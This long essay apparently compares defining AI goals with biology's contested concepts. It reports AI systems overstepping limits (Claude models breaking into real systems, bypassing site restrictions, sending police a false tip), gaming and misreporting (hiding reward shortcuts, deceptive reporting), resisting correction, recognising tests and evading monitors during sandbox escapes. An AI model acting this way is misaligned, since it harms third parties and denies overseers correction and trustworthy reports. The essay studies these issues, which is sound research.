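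Cooper and Khalidi are right that awareness isn't necessary for a loop, since barnyard grass went through the first phase without any. But in his reply Hacking does identify a difference in how members of a class can respond. Bacteria can adapt to a drug only after it has killed many of them, whereas a person can adapt to a test before anyone has used it, just by hearing about it.

AI models can respond in both ways. Training selects among their behaviours as a drug selects among bacteria, and their training text includes much discussion of how researchers test AI models. In practice, it matters whether information about the test changes what a model does, and it matters little whether the model is *aware* of a classification, in whatever sense Hacking intended.

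An interactive kind can still be useful. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is Wrong about Human Kinds*, argues that feedback doesn't prevent human kinds from being natural kinds. Tsou (2025) adds that some things that human scientists classify stay stable despite the feedback, so predictions about them remain reliable. Even if AI models respond to tests, some facts about their goals may be stable enough to study.

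### A penalty on written reasoning

A mistake in a training run at Google created a situation similar to the rice paddy. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers see when a model is planning a shortcut, a way to earn reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

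Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

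This was one small run that wasn't part of any released model, and even at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. In a similar Google run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that the model intended to hide anything. The penalty made mentioned shortcuts less rewarding than unmentioned ones, and selection would produce the same pattern in a model that did not represent the reason for it.

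### Models that recognise tests

There is also evidence that AI systems have the knowledge that anticipation requires. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening. A Chinese news account of the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

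A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without recognising a test. If it considers this in 96% of tests and 96% of real tasks, the thought doesn't help it distinguish the two. If it does so in 96% of tests but only 12% of real tasks, the thought is eight times as likely in a test, and the model could use that to behave differently. The 96% figure for tests alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

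Some evidence suggests that these thoughts affect behaviour. In an automated audit, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating a situation as a test, and a judge model scored how far these signs were connected to what Mythos did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge scored 43% of transcripts as ones where the awareness shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The paper rightly criticises Anthropic's report for not making clear whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

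A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack software belonging to real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that everything is simulated.

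AISI also measured how well models can evade a monitor when researchers ask them to. The models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while the monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

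### How much of this biology has faced

Selection by a test has clear parallels in biology, so this part of the problem supports the argument from biology. Farmers, doctors and laboratories dealt with organisms that their own tests had selected, and did so without precise definitions. They weren't always successful. Barnyard grass, for example, is still one of the world's worst weeds.

AI training is much faster than the evolution of weeds. Barnyard grass took hundreds of generations to resemble rice, while a training run can update a model thousands of times in weeks. This speed is less exceptional compared with bacteria, which can evolve resistance in days. A more important difference is how each process finds improvements. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help an organism pass a test. In training, developers use an algorithm that estimates which parameter changes would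 raise a model's score and makes those changes, whether the score would rise because of better work or a grader's mistake.

Researchers' concepts are also more likely to affect the things they classify in alignment than in biology. A zoologist who adopts a new species concept doesn't change which birds survive, and the Swedish chlamydia tests were an unusual case in which a laboratory's criterion affected what spread. Alignment researchers regularly build their idea of good behaviour into graders and release tests, which determine what training reinforces and which models are released. If developers used a measure of goal-directedness in this way, they might end up with models whose goals the measure couldn't detect.

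An AI model's potential to anticipate tests has no good parallel outside the study of humans. A model could read about a new test in its training text, or infer from a test's artificial details what the researchers want to know, whereas bacteria couldn't learn that Swedish laboratories had started testing for a different stretch of DNA. Psychologists and tax inspectors have long worked with subjects who can anticipate tests, but microbiologists haven't, so microbiology's success offers little guidance on how to manage this problem.

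### Sharper definitions and hidden tests

When a test fails, defining the concept more sharply helps if the new boundary is in the right place, but precision alone can make matters worse by showing exactly what will pass. British law, for example, spent years banning recreational drugs through precise lists of molecules and chemical families, and chemists got around the lists by selling slightly different molecules. In 2016 a new law banned the supply of anything people take for its psychoactive effect, with exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and nicotine. "Psychoactive effect" is vaguer than a chemical formula but harder to evade, because a drug without the effect wouldn't sell.

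The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose a regulator banned AI systems that store a long-term goal in their parameters. A developer, or training itself, could produce a model that writes its goal in a file and reads it back at the start of each task. The parameters would then contain no long-term goal, but the model and the file together would behave as if they had one. The regulator could extend the definition to cover files, and perhaps then groups of models that pass the goal to one another. Each version would be precise but leave another gap. A criterion tied to the harm, such as whether the system breaks its promises when doing so benefits it, has no such gap, because a system can escape it only by keeping its promises. Wentworth is looking for criteria, which he calls true names, that are both precise and hard to evade. But a criterion that is hard to evade can be good enough for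 a particular decision even if it is imprecise.

Even a perfect criterion needs a test, and a model may be able to pass the test without meeting the criterion. The other response is to keep the test out of training. Geneticists could identify the rice-like weeds because farmers had never selected against their DNA sequences, and Google's comparison run suggests that written reasoning stays more informative when graders don't see it. Dragan and Popa cite this result as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. As with the weeds in American rice fields, leaving the evidence alone keeps the problem visible but doesn't remove it, so developers must find another way to reduce the unwanted behaviour.

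A hidden test also loses value with use. Suppose that a developer's models are all dangerous, and that the test misses each one with a probability of 5%. If the developer retrains after every failure and releases the first model that passes, the chance of releasing a dangerous one within 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The test was never part of training, but the developer has used it to select models by hand. She can reduce the problem by limiting the number of attempts, investigating why a model failed before retraining it, and saving a second test of a different kind for the final decision. The second test helps most if it catches the models that the first one misses, just as doctors combine tuberculosis drugs so that bacteria resistant to one are killed by another.

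A model may be able to recognise a test even if developers kept it out of training. So developers need what cheema calls evaluation invariance, which means that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. They could check for this with a method like that of Højmark and colleagues, by changing whether copies of a model believe they are being tested and comparing how the copies behave. The comparison would not require a general definition of a goal, but a model that is good at recognising tests may also recognise this one.

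## Are mistakes about AI goals harder to undo than mistakes in biology?

A developer who learns that a released model cheated on its safety tests can usually withdraw the model and retrain it, but some mistakes leave nobody able to correct them. In 1976 the controllers of the Viking 1 lander freed its jammed sampling arm by radio. Six years later they sent it new instructions for charging its batteries, which overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth, and they never regained contact. They could fix the arm because the radio still worked, whereas the later mistake cut off the link they needed to correct it.

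### The argument that there is only one attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that AI developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods must work the first time on a system that is strong enough. Developers can catch a weak system misbehaving and change it. A serious fault in a strong system's goals could kill everyone, and the system wouldn't let anyone repair the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach afterwards.

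In one respect, AI systems are harder to test than space probes. A weak AI system might behave well only because it is weak, whereas a probe's good behavior on the ground isn't caused by its being there. If an AI system can't escape from its developers' computers, the fact that it stays there is little evidence of what it would do if it could leave.

In his essay for Conjecture, Shimi contrasts alignment with the Apollo programme. The Saturn V rocket's engines made it shake violently, other engines blew up, and sheets of metal warped. Engineers tested everything in as many conditions as they could and redesigned whatever broke. Shimi thinks developers would not get a second try with a strong, misguided optimiser. They would have to solve the problem before running such a system, or find a guarantee that they could experiment on it safely, which he considers almost as hard.

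Apollo also suggests the reply that what matters is how much people can learn from the attempts they survive. A fatal mistake rules out another attempt in any activity, including mountaineering. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew their lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back, so when Apollo 11 landed two months later, only the last part of the descent was new.

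### Systems that help to correct themselves

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first attempt where failure would be fatal. But in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that they can learn useful things from experiments and failures before then. For example, researchers can study deception in models too weak to do much harm with it. On this view, most kinds of mistake will show up early, in a milder form.

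Christiano had already given a reason in 2017 to think that alignment doesn't have to be exact. He called an AI system corrigible if it helps people notice and fix its faults, for instance by keeping them informed and not resisting when they shut it down. He argued that a sufficiently corrigible system would tend to become more so, because it would help its developers remove its remaining faults. The developers would then only need to start with a system within a broad range of acceptable ones.

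A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a system has faults of total size 10. Before each new version, it helps its developers remove half of them, and training then adds new faults of size 1. The total falls from 10 to 6, then to 4 and 3, and settles at 2. Starting with 12 instead of 10 would hardly change this result. If the system instead protects its faults, so that they grow by 10% with each version before training adds 1, the total rises from 10 to about 42 after ten versions.

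So corrigibility would greatly reduce the need for a precise definition of a goal. The difficulty is making sure that the system is in the region where faults shrink. Yudkowsky doubts that this region is easy to reach, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. The system's idea of correction might also be faulty. A system that wants its developers to be *satisfied* that they have corrected it will remove the faults they can see and leave the others. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader later in training, which gives this worry some empirical support.

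Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, treats the problem as one of generalisation without room for error. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) he distinguishes safe inputs, on which a badly behaved AI system could not do irrecoverable harm, from dangerous inputs, on which it could. Developers can test a system only on safe inputs, and they need it to behave well on dangerous ones the first time. He suggests four steps:

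1. Get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs.
2. Make sure that it isn't scheming when it does so.
3. Study how systems generalise from one kind of safe input to another, until it is possible to predict how they will generalise to dangerous ones.
4. Give instructions that rule out the harmful behaviour.

This is a more modest aim than a worst-case guarantee, because the system has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, and developers can keep the number of those small. It also makes the one-attempt argument easier to assess. For the third step, researchers could train a model on one set of safe inputs and test their predictions of how it will behave on a very different set. If such predictions kept succeeding, researchers would have more reason to trust their predictions about dangerous inputs. None of this requires a general definition of a goal, but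 the second step does require a way to detect one particular kind of hidden goal, which is the problem facing the researcher who must approve a release. If she gets this step wrong, the results of the third step are weak evidence, because a scheming system can generalise as predicted for as long as it needs to hide its goal and then behave differently.

### Mistakes that developers corrected in 2026

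Several incidents in 2026 show how developers discover and correct mistakes in practice. In one, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip through a form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but not to submit forms.

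The tip did no known harm. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it. But the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

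Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal effects on the world. It called most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. In response, Anthropic began to change its training. It also cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

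More serious incidents took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it. Anthropic found three of the break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it identified transcripts that this search had missed, which revealed a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

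OpenAI had a similar experience when its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week later. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and monitor them more closely. It held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August under stricter requirements.

In September OpenAI also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

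These events support the view that developers can find many mistakes early. The companies discovered the faults in systems too weak to prevent a correction. The corrections took weeks, and no one died. OpenAI's decision is especially encouraging because the two tests measured parts of what Christiano calls corrigibility. A model that exceeds its authority and misreports what it did is harder to correct, and OpenAI didn't need a theory of goals to notice this behavior before customers had the model.

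The evidence on whether the models themselves are corrigible is mixed. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide what it had done and sometimes tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. Persistence is also a bad sign, since a system that works around a web page's restrictions might also work around its developers' restrictions.

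The delays matter more than the small amount of harm suggests. People can recover from a mistake only if they notice it and respond before its consequences stop them. An unread tip could have stayed in a spam folder for 81 years without harming anyone's ability to retrain Claude. If a system were copying itself to other companies' computers, its developers might have much less time than the week OpenAI took to notice the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's large search also depended on complete transcripts and on Claude reporting what other copies of Claude had done. Both might be missing if a system acted to avoid correction.

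Counting recoverable mistakes can't establish how often irrecoverable ones will happen. If a researcher observes no catastrophes in 3,000 independent trials, she can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. But a trial counts only if a catastrophe was possible in it. None of the models in these incidents seems to have been able to stop its developers from retraining it, so the number of relevant trials in 2026 was probably zero. And if an irrecoverable mistake killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Because these incidents were recoverable, the false tip is not evidence that a stronger Claude would seize power, nor is its discovery evidence that a stronger Claude would be caught.

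### Death and organ donation

Biologists and doctors also make mistakes that nobody can undo. A surgeon who removes a living patient's heart kills the patient, so transplant rules require donors of vital organs to be dead already. The decision to perform an irreversible act therefore depends on the concept of death, which is closely related to the concept of life.

People once handled uncertainty about death by waiting. In the nineteenth century, when many Europeans feared premature burial, several German cities kept corpses in waiting mortuaries until they began to rot. This gave a very wide safety margin and did little harm, because burials can be delayed. But doctors can't transplant a heart that has begun to rot. Ventilators made the problem more pressing, since they could keep a patient's heart beating for days or longer after the brain had been destroyed. If doctors waited for the heart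 to stop by itself, they would often lose the organs.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors declare patients dead if their brains had permanently stopped functioning. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1981 on which most American states based their own, a person is dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors test for the loss of brain function by checking for coma, absent reflexes and a failure to breathe when they disconnect the ventilator. They first rule out drugs and low body temperature, which can produce the same signs.

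The neurologist Alan Shewmon disputed that such patients are dead. In 1998 he collected about 175 cases in which a patient's body survived for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death, including a boy whose body had survived more than fourteen years. Robert Truog, an intensive care doctor, pointed out that some patients who pass the tests still release a brain hormone that regulates the body's water, so not quite all functions of the brain have stopped. From 2021 a committee of American lawyers tried to revise the model law, but gave up in 2023 because its members and advisers couldn't agree. Surgeons nevertheless transplanted about 41,000 organs from dead donors in the United States in 2024.

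For donors whose hearts have stopped, the margin is a waiting time, five minutes in many hospitals. Sonny Dhanani and colleagues (2021) followed 631 dying patients after doctors withdrew life support. Among the 480 whose recordings the researchers could check in full, the heart briefly restarted in 14%, and the longest pause before a restart was 4 minutes and 20 seconds, which is 40 seconds short of the five-minute wait. Critics object that the loss of circulation isn't *irreversible* after five minutes, because doctors could still try to restart the heart. Defenders say the loss only needs to be *permanent*, meaning that the heart won't restart by itself and nobody will restart it.

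Doctors needed a sharper criterion for death because the old margin would have ruled out most of the transplants they wanted to perform. But the criterion they adopted was a set of tests with a margin built in. They have used it for decades while philosophers and some doctors have continued to argue about what death is.

### Endangered species and hybrids

Extinction is also irreversible, and American law makes protection from it depend on the contested concept of a species. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, "species" includes subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct populations that interbreed. Most biologists would not use the word so broadly. Congress was trying to protect animals and plants before they went extinct, not to settle researchers' disagreement about what a species is.

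The snail darter, a small fish, shows the benefit of this breadth. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it would have destroyed the fish's only known habitat. Congress later exempted the dam, and the fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers and found more elsewhere. In 2025 a team led from Yale University concluded from DNA and anatomy that the snail darter was a population of the stargazing darter, not a separate species. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who had argued for the fish in court, disputed this. If the Yale team is right, the fish was misclassified, but it might still have qualified for protection as a distinct population.

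Hybrids show what can happen when officials define what is protected more narrowly. By 1980 only a few dusky seaside sparrows were left, all male. Biologists proposed crossing them with females of a related subspecies and then breeding the offspring back towards the dusky form. The Fish and Wildlife Service declined to support the plan, partly because government lawyers had concluded that the Endangered Species Act did not protect hybrids, and the last dusky seaside sparrow died in 1987.

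The government withdrew that legal opinion in 1990. In 1991 the geneticist Stephen O'Brien and Ernst Mayr, who had popularised the biological species concept, criticised it in *Science*. They argued that subspecies interbreed naturally and that officials shouldn't deny an animal protection because some of its ancestors came from another subspecies. In 1995 biologists released eight female pumas from Texas among the Florida panthers, which were suffering from inbreeding. There were about 20 to 30 panthers then, and there are probably 120 to 230 now. The government still has no general rule about hybrids and decides case by case.

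In both cases, officials could err on the side of protecting animals of uncertain status without settling on a definition of species. This approach can extend protection too widely, since a rule that protected every animal with some ancestry from an endangered wolf could cover most of the coyotes in a region. Officials would then need a narrower criterion, such as a maximum share of foreign ancestry, but they could choose one without agreeing on what a species is.

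### Mirror-image bacteria

The best biological parallel to the one-attempt argument concerns mirror-image bacteria, which don't exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror images of some of these molecules, and someone might one day build a whole bacterium from them.

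In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a bacterium from mirror-image molecules, although some of them had previously worked towards one. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect such a bacterium. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through soil, oceans, crops and people, and nobody would have a reliable way to remove it. The scientists thought that building one would take at least a decade, and that neither laboratory safety measures nor built-in weaknesses would make it safe enough. They recommended that funders not pay for the work.

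Jack Szostak, who co-wrote the warning, had said that definitions of life contributed nothing to his subject, and the warning didn't depend on one either. It concerned what a self-replicating bacterium made of mirror-image molecules would do to other organisms, and chemists can determine exactly whether a bacterium is made of such molecules. It would be just as dangerous if somebody proved that it wasn't really alive.

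The dispute is about how far short of mirror-image life research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make good drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that research on such molecules should continue and that mirror-image life is still far away. Others want to stop before anyone makes a mirror-image ribosome, the structure cells use to build proteins, because making one would remove one of the main obstacles to a complete mirror-image cell. Both sides can identify the exact molecule at issue.

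Biology does face mistakes that can't be undone, such as creating a mirror-image bacterium, and biologists have dealt with this one by deciding not to try. AI developers are in a harder position for two reasons. Companies already earn billions from AI models and expect to earn more from stronger ones, while hardly anyone would profit from a mirror-image bacterium soon. An AI system with the wrong goal might also work out how its developers intended to stop it, whereas a bacterium would spread without any plan.

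### How wide should the margin be?

Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous AI system costs 1,000 times as much as wrongly holding back a safe one. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, and let the cost of holding back a safe system be 1. Clearing the system then has an expected cost of 1,000p, and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − p. It is better to hold the system back if

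1,000p > 1 − p, or p > 1/1,001 ≈ 0.1%.

A researcher who follows this rule should hold a system back if there is more than about one chance in a thousand that it would act dangerously. She doesn't have to be sure that it has a dangerous goal, or even that its disposition counts as a goal. Holding the system back is also easier to reverse than releasing it, because she can test it again later.

Passing a good test may not be enough. Suppose that 10% of systems like this one are dangerous, and that the test passes every safe system but also misses 5% of the dangerous ones. After a pass, the probability that the system is dangerous is

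(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.55%,

which is more than five times the limit. If a second test also misses 5% and its mistakes are independent, the probability after two passes falls to about 0.03%, and she can clear the system. She has made the decision safer by adding a test, without changing her concept of a goal.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. To leave a margin for error, she uses a cautious rule that holds back all the dangerous systems and 180 of the safe ones. If holding back a safe system counts as a loss of 1 and releasing a dangerous one as a loss of 1,000, the rule's total loss is 180. A sharper concept of a dangerous goal might let her release those 180 safe systems too, but it would reduce the expected loss only if it missed fewer than 0.18% of the dangerous systems. New concepts are rarely that reliable, so she should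 keep the margin.

If the cautious rule instead holds back 855 of the 900 safe systems, a sharper concept could save up to 855, and it could miss up to about 0.86% of the dangerous systems before it did more harm than good. That standard is still demanding, but nearly five times looser. The cautious rule probably does more harm than holding back 855 safe systems, because a company that can release almost nothing may abandon the rule or lose its customers to a less careful rival. Transplant surgeons were in a similar position in 1968, when waiting for the heart to stop would have meant losing most of the organs they needed.

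If the mistake could kill everyone, a ratio of 1,000 is far too low. At a ratio of a million, the researcher should hold a system back if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 0.0001%. No existing test could show that a highly capable system is that safe, so she would have to hold back every such system. A much more precise concept of a goal might help, and so would making the mistake less harmful. If limits on what the system can access and a reliable way to shut it down reduced the ratio to 10, she could clear a system with up to about a 9% chance of being dangerous.

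## Does it matter that AI systems are built and organisms are found?

Developers can limit what an AI system has access to because they build it and decide where it runs. Zoologists had no such control over the platypus, which they found in the wild. This difference might seem to make "goal" easier to define, since people who build a thing ought to know what they put into it.

"AI systems are built" can mean that their makers understand them, that their makers can choose what to make, or that their makers can inspect and copy the result. Developers understand their models poorly and only partly control what training produces, but they can inspect and copy a model far more easily than a biologist can inspect and copy an animal.

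### Maker's knowledge

Philosophers use the term "maker's knowledge" for the understanding people have of a thing because they made it. Thomas Hobbes appealed to this idea in 1656 to explain why people can prove theorems in geometry but not in the study of nature. He wrote that we draw the lines and figures of geometry ourselves, but can only infer the construction of natural bodies from their effects.

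Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) about fields such as engineering, medicine and architecture, which study what might exist as well as what does. *Towards a Philosophy of Science of the Artificial*, an essay on the book, compares the natural sciences to making maps and these fields to making blueprints. Simon didn't assume that makers know everything about their products. He described an artefact as a meeting point between its inner environment (its materials and organisation) and the surroundings in which it has to work. As long as the inner environment suits the surroundings, nobody needs to know much about the inside. In normal traffic, for example, a bridge is just a fairly smooth, level surface, and people discover the properties of its materials when they overload it.

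AI developers know even less about the inside of what they build than bridge builders do. Engineers write the program that trains a neural network, but the network consists of billions of numbers set by training. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI systems as grown, not crafted. A developer can know the whole training procedure and still be wrong about what it produces. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it.

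The same procedure can also produce very different models. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model choose its own rewards for answering questions that were mostly about itself. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, though half of them worded the request for a reward differently. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China, and another rewarded itself for announcing that its answer deserved full marks. Nobody could have predicted these personalities by reading the code, though Zhong calls this a toy project, and training with a fixed grader probably produces less varied results.

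### Biology on a language model

Developers don't understand a model just because they built it, so they have to investigate it, and some have borrowed biologists' methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model from parts that were easier to interpret and traced how those parts influenced one another as it responded to a single prompt. They then checked the result by suppressing or swapping the corresponding activity in the original model, much as a geneticist disables a gene to see what changes.

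When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represented Texas and then used that to reach Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model represented candidates for the last word, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

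The team also examined a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading and keep quiet about it. The team found that training had linked the model's representations of those flaws to its representation of the assistant character it plays. A researcher approving a release would like to find something close to this, although the team knew in advance which goal to look for.

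The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples are successes. Even in those cases, it captured only part of the computation, and it did not explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to. Understanding the response to a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours.

Models may be more neatly organised inside than researchers have assumed. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who audited the neurons of an open model, Qwen3-32B. About 90% of them seemed to have one main job, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. This is still a working hypothesis, but if it holds for other models, understanding a whole network could be much more feasible. Researchers who knew what each part does would still have to work out what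 the parts do together.

### A cell with 149 mysteries

Biologists also build organisms without fully understanding them. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a chemically synthesised genome, copied from that of a natural species. They encoded in its DNA an inaccurate version of the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand".

The team then tried to design a cell with as few genes as possible. Their first design, which relied mainly on what biologists knew about the functions of genes, did not produce a living cell. They succeeded in 2016 after systematically disrupting genes to find which ones the cell could do without. The new cell, JCVI-syn3.0, had 473 genes, and nobody knew what 149 of them did. It also tended to divide into cells of odd shapes and sizes. Researchers later restored normal division by putting back seven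 genes, five of which had unknown functions.

The team had chosen every gene in JCVI-syn3.0 and could read all of its DNA, so building a thing and knowing its exact composition don't guarantee understanding in biology either. Nguyen thinks AI has an advantage in principle because a neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so its equations can't misdescribe it the way a physicist's equations may misdescribe a real object. They are still hard to interpret. Biologists can often assign a question to a level, such as the molecule or the cell, but it is frequently unclear whether a neural network's behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training data or the training process.

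### Choosing what to build

If it is unclear whether some systems have goals, developers could try to avoid building those systems and stick to tools such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, which hardly anyone would describe as wanting something. *Towards a Philosophy of Science of the Artificial* makes the related point that the design of very capable AI can matter a great deal for safety, because a single large system might be harder to interpret, while a group of smaller ones might collude.

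Makers can also stipulate a concept and build things that fit it. In 1970 Edgar Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, described the relational database on paper, and engineers then built databases to match. Zoologists could never have settled the species problem this way. But once the word "relational" helped sell databases, companies began applying it more loosely. By 1985 so many were using it for their older products that Codd published a list of rules for deciding which ones qualified.

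A developer could similarly stipulate that a system is short-sighted if it chooses its actions only for their effects within the current task, and then try to build only short-sighted systems. If she wrote the program by hand, she could check the code. If she trained it, she could reward it only for results within the task, but she would still have to find out what it had learned, because the designers of the coin game also rewarded only what they wanted and their system learned something else.

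A developer who sells only simple tools may also lose customers to a company that sells agents. Customers pay for agents that keep going when something gets in their way, and the persistence that worried Anthropic in 2026 is an excess of the same quality. The decision to hold back therefore belongs partly to investors and governments, who have sometimes made such decisions. The essay on Simon credits a ban with stopping both human cloning and the research that would have made it cheaper and more convenient, but few people had much money to lose from that ban.

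Developers still have some control. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved models' behaviour on dozens of benchmarks. The improvement extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted when people tried to undermine it. This is good evidence that developers can move a model's usual behaviour in a chosen direction. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, because a model that had only learned what evaluators like would also do better on many benchmarks.

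Biologists have sometimes built organisms to meet a strict criterion. In 2015 George Church's laboratory at Harvard redesigned *E. coli* so that several of its essential proteins worked only if they contained an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. When the researchers tried to grow about a trillion of these cells without the amino acid, they detected no survivors. They could test directly whether the cells depended on that chemical, but a developer who wants a model without dangerous goals has no equally direct test.

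### Copies and controls

Developers have a much clearer advantage in what they can do with a finished model. They can read every number in it and record everything it computes. They can also save a model partway through training, make identical copies and train each copy differently.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Starting from three saved points, the researchers continued training with the original reward model, as a placebo, and with one that gave a larger reward for two kinds of formatting. They did this at three strengths of a penalty, β, that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, which made 18 runs. In theory the final increase in formatting should be proportional to 1/β, so doubling the penalty should halve it. In fact the increase was roughly proportional to β^−0.46, so doubling the penalty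 reduced it by only about

1 − 2^−0.46 ≈ 27%.

The researchers conjecture that training has a further restraining effect, similar to an extra penalty. They found signs of it in another test when they raised the reward, but not when they lowered it, so the explanation is incomplete. Still, they could compare each altered run with a nearly identical one, which few people who study wild animals can do.

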